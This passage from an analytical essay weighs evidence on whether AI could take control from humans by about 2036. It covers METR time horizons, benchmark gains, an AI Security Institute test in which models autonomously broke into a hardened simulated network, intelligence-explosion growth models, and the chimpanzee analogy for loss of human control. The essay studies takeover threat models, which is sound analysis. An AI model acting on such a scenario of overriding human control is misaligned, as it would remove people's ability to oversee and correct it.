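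If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, it must double seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year (16 × 2⁷ = 2,048). At 131 days per doubling, that would take two and a half years, until November 2028. At 196 days, it would take three and three-quarter years, until February 2030. The 15-month difference matters a great deal for Christiano's three-year warning but much less for a claim about 2036.

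Forecasters who relied mainly on the slower rate have done badly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

### Why the measure fails for very long tasks

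To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January suite that took more than eight hours, only five had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the extrapolated dates by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any individual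 horizon.

Equal multiples of time may also not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a year. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size, so even the word "exponential" describes the charted results more accurately than the underlying ability.

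METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Tests that were hard in 2025

Other tests have the opposite problem, because models already score close to the maximum. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult questions from experts in many fields. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. People could solve all of these environments when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026.

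| Test | First best score | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |

On the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the best-known model of May 2025 scored 3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which is too new for a comparison with 2025, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

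These pairs of scores slightly exaggerate the progress. The later models sometimes had tools or revised questions, and test makers tend to choose questions that existing models get wrong, which guarantees low scores at first. But the gains are too large for these effects to explain them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also kept rising after the first easy gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) put the best score at about 25% in October 2025, a third of the current best.

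### Breaking into networks

Hacking bears more directly on control than mathematics does. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted any way in. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

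The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. But AI has also found weaknesses in software that people use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. In hacking, the first premise already looks close to true, at least against targets that aren't actively defended. This does not settle the second premise, that such a lead would let AI prevail, because defenders can use the same models.

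### What the scores leave out

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

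This is a high standard, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2's average of 82% also suggests that it often came close. But the weaknesses Epoch describes are mostly failures of judgement, and METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of programs that either run or fail, but nobody can quickly mark a choice of research direction.

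In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses that METR's tasks also hardly ever penalize mistakes or require the agent to use scarce resources well, and never involve other agents who cooperate or compete. A takeover attempt would involve all of these. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold itself, pointing out that a graph of tasks an AI gets right half the time does not measure reliability at all.

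OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

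Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is a lower level than METR's but a similar rate of growth. The 80% horizon, by the same rough method, rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tasks and tools, and at nine minutes for Google. He argues that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing. Extending each trend to a working year of 2,000 hours shows how much depends on the reliability one asks for:

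| Measure | Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success, fast rate | 16 hours | 131 days | late 2028 |
| METR's tests, 50% success, slow rate | 16 hours | 196 days | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's own work, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | late 2030 |
| OpenAI's own work, 80% success | 16 minutes | 18 months | mid-2040s |

The last row is the least reliable because it extrapolates seven months of data over twenty years, and because OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. It is still a real argument for a date after 2036 if a takeover would need long plans to work reliably. The other rows matter more if AI could make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

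AI agents are also weak at long projects. METR compared how much people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement in a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 a run, but the best two gained only about 1% and 1.5%. People gave better value than the models on budgets above $3,300, and possibly on smaller ones. These results date from July, and stronger models have come out since.

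Most people also get better at a job by doing it. METR's human times are for a newcomer, such as a freelancer, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes the newcomer 16 hours might take the expert under two. A new employee can become that expert within a year or so, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it depends on notes and any documents it can take in. Learning on the job is one of the missing pieces Hassabis named, and solving it could bring a sudden improvement that none of these trends would have predicted.

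AI's physical abilities also lag, though less than they did. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That task is still much simpler than repairing a power station. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated two-armed robot.

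### Money, chips and electricity

All of these trends occurred while companies were spending more on computing every year. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, with AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). That is growth of about 16% a year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Computing power can grow faster than this because new chips do more with the same electricity, but the agency also describes delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and they will not build them all.

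AI companies could run short of money before they run short of electricity. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Fortune reports that its annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November. Companies in this position can keep expanding only while investors expect much larger revenues later. So far investors do, and Anthropic's recent share offering was very successful.

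Greater efficiency makes up for some of this. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Existing abilities become cheap very quickly, so a shortage of electricity would not stop them spreading. But the cost of creating new abilities does not necessarily fall as fast.

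Slower growth in computing power would still give people more time, as an invented example shows. Suppose extra computing power makes training three times as effective each year and better methods triple that again, for a ninefold yearly gain. If the contribution from computing power fell to 1.5 times a year, the overall gain would be 4.5-fold. Progress that would have taken seven years would then take just over ten, so a milestone due at the end of 2033 would slip to early 2037. The real delay could be longer, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need computing power. A shortage of computing power would also limit how many agents could run at once, and Christiano's scenario involves billions of them.

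*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January data, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The forecast is based on reinforcement learning, which used to take such a tiny share of computing budgets that companies could increase it much faster than the budgets themselves. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as total spending. By October 2026 this slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic, where METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI's help with the research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

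### What to expect by 2036, and where a slowdown would show

By 2036 AI will very probably be better than the best people at most work that a computer can check, including hacking and much of research. It is nearly there in some areas, and even if progress slowed sharply, it would have almost a decade to get there in the others. AI also seems more likely than not to surpass the best people by 2036 at work that depends on judgement over months, because every trend based on a 50% success rate reaches that level at least five years earlier. There is much less evidence about persuasion and planning against opponents who react, which none of these tests measures. It is therefore reasonable to give the first premise the 84% probability it needs in the four-step argument, but the measurements alone would not justify a much higher figure.

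A slowdown would be hard to see at first in the scores that get the most attention. A test on which models already score 97% can't measure much further improvement. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned more than three and a half doublings, which is so imprecise that progress could stall for a year before anyone was sure. Electricity figures are precise but arrive late, and companies can improve their models without using more power. OpenAI's success rate on real tasks of four to eight hours is probably the best early indicator, because at 35% it has plenty of room to rise or fall, and the company has tracked it monthly. If it stayed near 35% through two or three new models, on work of similar difficulty, that would be the first good sign that the trend had broken. Outsiders could check for a similar stall at other companies only if those companies published comparable figures, and Naam complains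 that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

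## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress

If AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress may be much faster than the growth rates of the past few years suggest. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each round of progress comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him and disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

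No other assumption does as much to shorten the forecasts, including Christiano's three-year warning.

### When AI could take over the programming

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, starts with programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo thought one was as likely as not to exist by mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland thought the same for mid-2030. Both dates were about a year and a half earlier than their estimates three months before.

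Those forecasts relied on METR's time horizons, and nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August 2026 the group therefore gave most weight to a different measure, uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the group subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

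months needed = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is just over four doublings, or 21 months. Less favourable inputs give later dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to 20x | Date |
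|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 66 | early 2032 |

The wait depends most on how long AI's help to programmers takes to double. If that help grows half as fast, the wait doubles, but if AI helps programmers only a fifth as much as Kokotajlo thinks, the wait grows by just a year. The final figure has little effect. The group's full model puts the automated coder at 32x in the median case, which adds less than four months.

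The evidence for these inputs is poor. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. If those estimates are right, the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. He accepts that the staff probably exaggerate. He points out that a constant exaggeration would leave the trend much the same, but the exaggeration could grow if staff become more enthusiastic as the tools improve.

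METR measured programmers' speed directly and found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this is an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At five months a doubling, the gap between 1.2x and 4x amounts to only about 20 months, so a dispute about today's uplift can't by itself push the automated coder past 2036. Only much slower growth could do that, perhaps because the last programming tasks turn out to be far harder than the rest.

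Brendan Halstead, who also works on the forecasts, thought the group's model was too confident. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60% to allow for mistakes nobody has thought of. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits, so a deliberate slowdown would make them too early.

### Whether AI can choose the experiments

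Automating coding would not automate the rest of research. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time (an invented figure) and AI makes it 20 times faster. The researcher then gets only 1.9 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.525), because the other half takes as long as before. Much of that other half is working out which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill researchers call taste.

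*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this with eight open-ended research tasks, such as training a small language model or choosing the text to train one on. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model scored 2x.

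Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. The best models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These numbers matter because halving the number of wasted experiments helps a lab about as much as doubling the speed of its chips.

In the same tests, the quality of a model's final result relative to the expert's, without adjusting for how much computing the model used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the best answer they reach is improving slowly. They also benefited from a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried did roughly half as well, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The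 models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from luck, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result held up.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas. Most combined or adjusted published methods. None contained an invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent much, so the test can't show whether AI could match what the best researchers do over several months.

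It also doesn't cover the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by having models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another human. Researchers' opinions are not the same as results, but this is discouraging for those who hope that AI will solve alignment during an intelligence explosion. AI may become good at making models more capable before it can tell which safety research is worth doing.

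### Forecasts of full automation

People close to the work still expect full automation fairly soon. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reluctantly gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Christiano wrote in September that OpenAI had predicted it might have the necessary abilities within 18 months. His own estimate was several months to several years. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026) that he expects full automation around 2030 or 2031.

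OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Nobody outside the company can check those results, and it has commercial reasons to sound confident, but Pachocki was arguing for caution. He said no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he repeated his call for international coordination. He also said that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that it has passed up better mathematical ability to do this. Companies are therefore working hard to automate research, which is a reason to expect automated research earlier than trends in general ability would suggest.

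### When progress would feed on itself

Economists have a standard model of research that shows what might happen next. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a given computer can do, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ.

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A higher β means each further percentage gain takes more effort.

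Until recently, *R* grew because companies hired more people and bought more chips. If AI does the research, better software also raises *R*, because the same chips can do the work of more researchers. In the simplest case, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1). Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

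Suppose the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5:

| λ | λ/β | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 45 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 84 months | 11 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly software progress. Those for pretraining alone range from 1.5-fold to threefold, and the two for the whole process of building a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold. At those last two rates, a 1,000-fold gain equals between three and six years of recent progress. In the top row, that gain takes almost four years, which few people would call an explosion. A ratio slightly above 1 eventually produces runaway growth, but the growth starts slowly.

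A sudden change would more likely come when AI first took over the research. If AI could do the work of ten times as many researchers as the company employed, the pace would jump at once by a factor of 10^λ, which is about four when λ is 0.6 and two and a half when it is 0.4. Ten doublings would then take 11 months or 33 months, respectively. A tenfold increase in research labor is plausible, given that an average run in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. So AI could compress years of progress into a much shorter time even if λ/β were below 1 and the pace later fell. Greenblatt's median guess is that full automation would bring four or five years' progress in one year.

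### Estimates of the ratio

Several economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate λ/β from the history of computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares their results. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio between 1 and 4. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used progress in computer vision to reach a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Others have estimated 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1.

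Tadepalli thinks a single ratio is too simple. If research effort were one quantity, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher at OpenAI, which he finds implausible. His model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them, and both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the whole process. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

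The range of tasks seems to be growing quickly enough, with a ratio of about 3.5. The case is weaker for efficiency, where the ratio is 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to work on, which has the opposite effect.

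Cunningham and colleagues reach a more sceptical conclusion by estimating how much each gain in ability helps the next round of research. They measure ability with Epoch AI's general index, on which the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think this figure is rising. The estimate could easily be wrong because it depends on engineers' own reports of how much more productive AI makes them.

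Better choice of experiments could close the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if their trend holds in real laboratories and AI directs all the research, progress becomes self-sustaining under most plausible inputs to the Cunningham model. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, this happens only under the more favourable inputs. When they replaced Kokotajlo's guess about research taste in the AI Futures Project's model with their trend, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The forecast is not very stable, since a trend based on eight tasks run on single chips shifted it by a year and a half.

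Given these arguments, self-sustaining acceleration has roughly even odds, and a large temporary speed-up looks considerably more likely than not. Christiano raised his estimate for sustained acceleration from a half to two thirds, and the new figure is reasonable but a little high for the public evidence. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would be expected early in an intelligence explosion, but also if AI had given researchers a single large boost.

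### Experiments need computing power

If experiments limit progress, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time in a queue for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. They looked at how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from people to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The further it falls below 1, the less they can do so, and at zero they can't at all.

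Their first model counts raw computing power and gives 2.58, so an explosion is possible. The second counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and these experiments need more computing power as the models grow. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would rule out an explosion in almost any realistic case. Both models use the same data, only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the result could be badly wrong. Their paper explains well why the question matters but gives little reason to prefer either answer.

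Greenblatt replies that researchers could often have made discoveries with much less computing power than they had. He thinks they could have trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to reason step by step and got interesting results in mathematics, if they had got many small technical details right. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the breakthrough came only after companies had vast amounts of computing power, if what had been missing was intelligence. Pachocki partly supports Patel. He describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made while building bigger computers, and says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

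This is the best objection to an intelligence explosion, but it is a much weaker reason to expect slow progress, because the supply of chips is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that it grows about 3.3 times a year. A company short of computing power for experiments would probably still advance at least as fast as it does now, with AI making better use of each experiment.

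### Ideas get harder to find

Some people, including the philosopher David Thorstad, doubt an intelligence explosion because good ideas become harder to find. In fields from farming to computer chips, keeping growth steady has taken more and more research. AI researchers have used up some easy gains too. They can remove duplicated text from the training data, or correct a bad balance between model size and the amount of data, only once.

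The growth model already includes this difficulty, as β, so it adds no reason for doubt beyond the estimates of λ/β. The objection is stronger against the assumption that β stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses half of a chip's capacity. An AI might improve it very quickly, but can never more than double its speed. If AI is mainly good at improvements of this kind, it could produce a spurt of progress that ends when they run out. Greenblatt expects some of the easy gains to be gone by 2030, but he thinks machine learning depends less on deep theory than mathematics does, and more on practical adjustments whose benefits add up. AI has already done very well in mathematics, so this reply is stronger than it would have been a year ago.

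### New models take time to train

A better training method doesn't improve existing AI models, so a company has to train a new one to benefit. The AI Futures Project had left this delay out of its forecasting model. When it added the delay in August, its estimate of the chance of a very fast intelligence explosion fell.

Retraining mostly rules out explosions that last weeks and has little effect on those that last years. Suppose training takes three months. In the slow-starting case above, where λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months, each of the first ten doublings takes longer than three months, so retraining isn't the main limit for nearly four years. If research effort jumped tenfold at the start, the first doubling would take only a month and a half, and retraining would hold it back immediately.

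Some improvements need no new model. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older Claude model think for longer between experiments, and it became about 1.4 times as efficient with computing, equal to six weeks of progress on their trend. (The confidence interval was wide enough to include no gain at all.)

### Narayanan on what AI would be automating

Narayanan accepts that a company might soon have an AI that builds its own successor, but says this could mean two very different things. In the keynote he published in AI as Normal Technology, he describes one scenario in which a model suggests many small changes, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automated way of adjusting settings, and engineers have had such tools for years. In the second, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose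 ideas go into AI. He expects the first soon and thinks the second is a long way off.

His reason is that AI learns best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can measure whether a model runs faster or costs less, but nobody knows how to score creativity. He also thinks people improve how they represent a problem as they work on it, which is why sleeping on a problem can help. Current systems, he believes, can't do this. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, and his team is testing agents on open-ended research problems.

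The TasteVal results fit his account fairly well, since the models succeeded by combining and adjusting known methods. But most of the human experts did the same, and perhaps most people at AI companies do too. If ordinary progress in AI consists largely of many modest improvements that a computer can check, a system without great creativity could still speed it up a lot. Narayanan's argument is stronger against the idea that such a system would quickly become superhuman at everything. It might become extremely good at training models that excel at checkable work, while judgement and invention improved far more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for this, and call it a "narrow" acceleration. Hacking would be one of the skills that improved quickly, so a narrow acceleration could still be dangerous.

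### How much the ten-year claim depends on this

Suppose AI takes over the research at the end of 2030, as Greenblatt roughly expects. That leaves 72 months until the end of 2036. Ten doublings of software would fit into that time at a ratio of 1.2 or 1.0, and even at 0.8 if research effort jumped tenfold at the start. Nobody knows whether ten doublings would be enough for superintelligence, but Greenblatt compares five years of recent progress to the gap between GPT-3 and the best models of mid-2026. A prediction that humans will lose control by 2036 could therefore be right even without an intelligence explosion. A prediction that it will happen within three years mostly depends on one, because AI would have to automate the research within a year or two and make a large jump straight afterwards.

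An explosion in AI progress would give people less time to respond. Christiano thinks that in the six months after AI research is fully automated, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. If a government took six months to write a rule, the rule could be out of date by the time it was finished.

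### What the companies could publish

AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle this question. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only the totals. The full list would show whether the tasks humans still do are disappearing or are the hard ones.

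Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. There is no public data on the last. To find out whether computing power is the bottleneck, a company could randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare the results. This would be expensive. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that extra staff would hardly help, an intelligence explosion would look much less likely.

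METR could also repeat its measurement at Anthropic. If the pace of progress had doubled again after another year, without faster growth in staff or computing power, that would be strong evidence that each advance was helping to speed up the next. If the pace were still only twice the original rate, that would suggest a one-time speedup.

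## What the chimpanzee analogy claims

If AI research speeds up, AI could become much more intelligent than people within a few years, but people would not necessarily lose control. Musk uses a comparison with chimpanzees to argue that they would. When Beddoes pressed him about the ten years, he answered that the gap in intelligence between AI and humans would be vastly greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge".

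In the transcript of *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk actually says that AI differs more from humans than "AI and chimpanzees" differ from each other. He evidently meant humans and chimpanzees, because an AI far above humans would be even further above chimpanzees. His earlier remarks make this clear. Business Insider reports that in 2019 he told Jack Ma, a co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, that AI would be to humans roughly what humans are to chimpanzees, and that the gap would probably be "much, much greater".

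Musk has used the comparison to make different points. He told Ma that chimpanzees can't really understand humans, who must seem to them like "strange aliens". In a 2018 interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he used it to talk about power, saying that humans pushed other primates into small habitats once they became much smarter than them. Beddoes replied to him in 2026 that people are an evolved form of chimpanzee and were swinging through the trees not so long ago. (Strictly, the two species share an ancestor that lived several million years ago.) Her remark suggests another argument, that a fairly short stretch of evolution made an enormous difference.

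### Where the comparison comes from

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, compared machines with other species on BBC radio in May 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes him asking where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at the right moments, he expected that they would feel humbled as a species. He said "the pig or the rat" might in theory overtake people too, but that nobody worries about this because people have lived with both animals for so long without seeing them get much cleverer.

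In another broadcast from about the same time, Turing went further, saying that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control". Gonçalves reads these passages as satire with a serious purpose, aimed largely at intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. He also thinks Turing really believed such machines were possible.

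I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, thought the gap would open through an intelligence explosion. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the whole sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ends the quotation just before that condition. The omission doesn't matter in a paper about how fast machine intelligence could grow, but the condition is the important part of the sentence for anyone asking about control.

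In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He uses the comparison to explain why the subject matters and makes the detailed case in the rest of the book. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "the gorilla problem" to the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell thinks they might, if developers build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them.

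Yudkowsky has also used chimpanzees to test other people's arguments. François Chollet, who later created the first ARC-AGI test, had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible, partly because exceptionally clever people don't gain exceptional power. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon, given that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. This is a good reply, because differences within one species don't limit what a different kind of mind can do. But it only removes an objection, and Yudkowsky said he was not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

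The comparison can therefore support at least three different claims, and it is possible to accept one without the others.

### The more intelligent species decides

Musk's answer to Beddoes, like Bostrom's remark about gorillas, amounts to this:

1. When one species is much more intelligent than another, it ends up deciding the other's fate.
2. AI will be much more intelligent than humans.
3. AI will stand in the same relation to humans as a more intelligent species does to a less intelligent one.
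4. Therefore AI will end up deciding the fate of humans.

The conclusion doesn't require AI to be hostile or people to suffer. Gorillas in a well-run reserve may live safely, but that is because people have decided to protect them, and people could change their minds. Musk's forecast of great abundance in a world that humans do not run is consistent with the conclusion.

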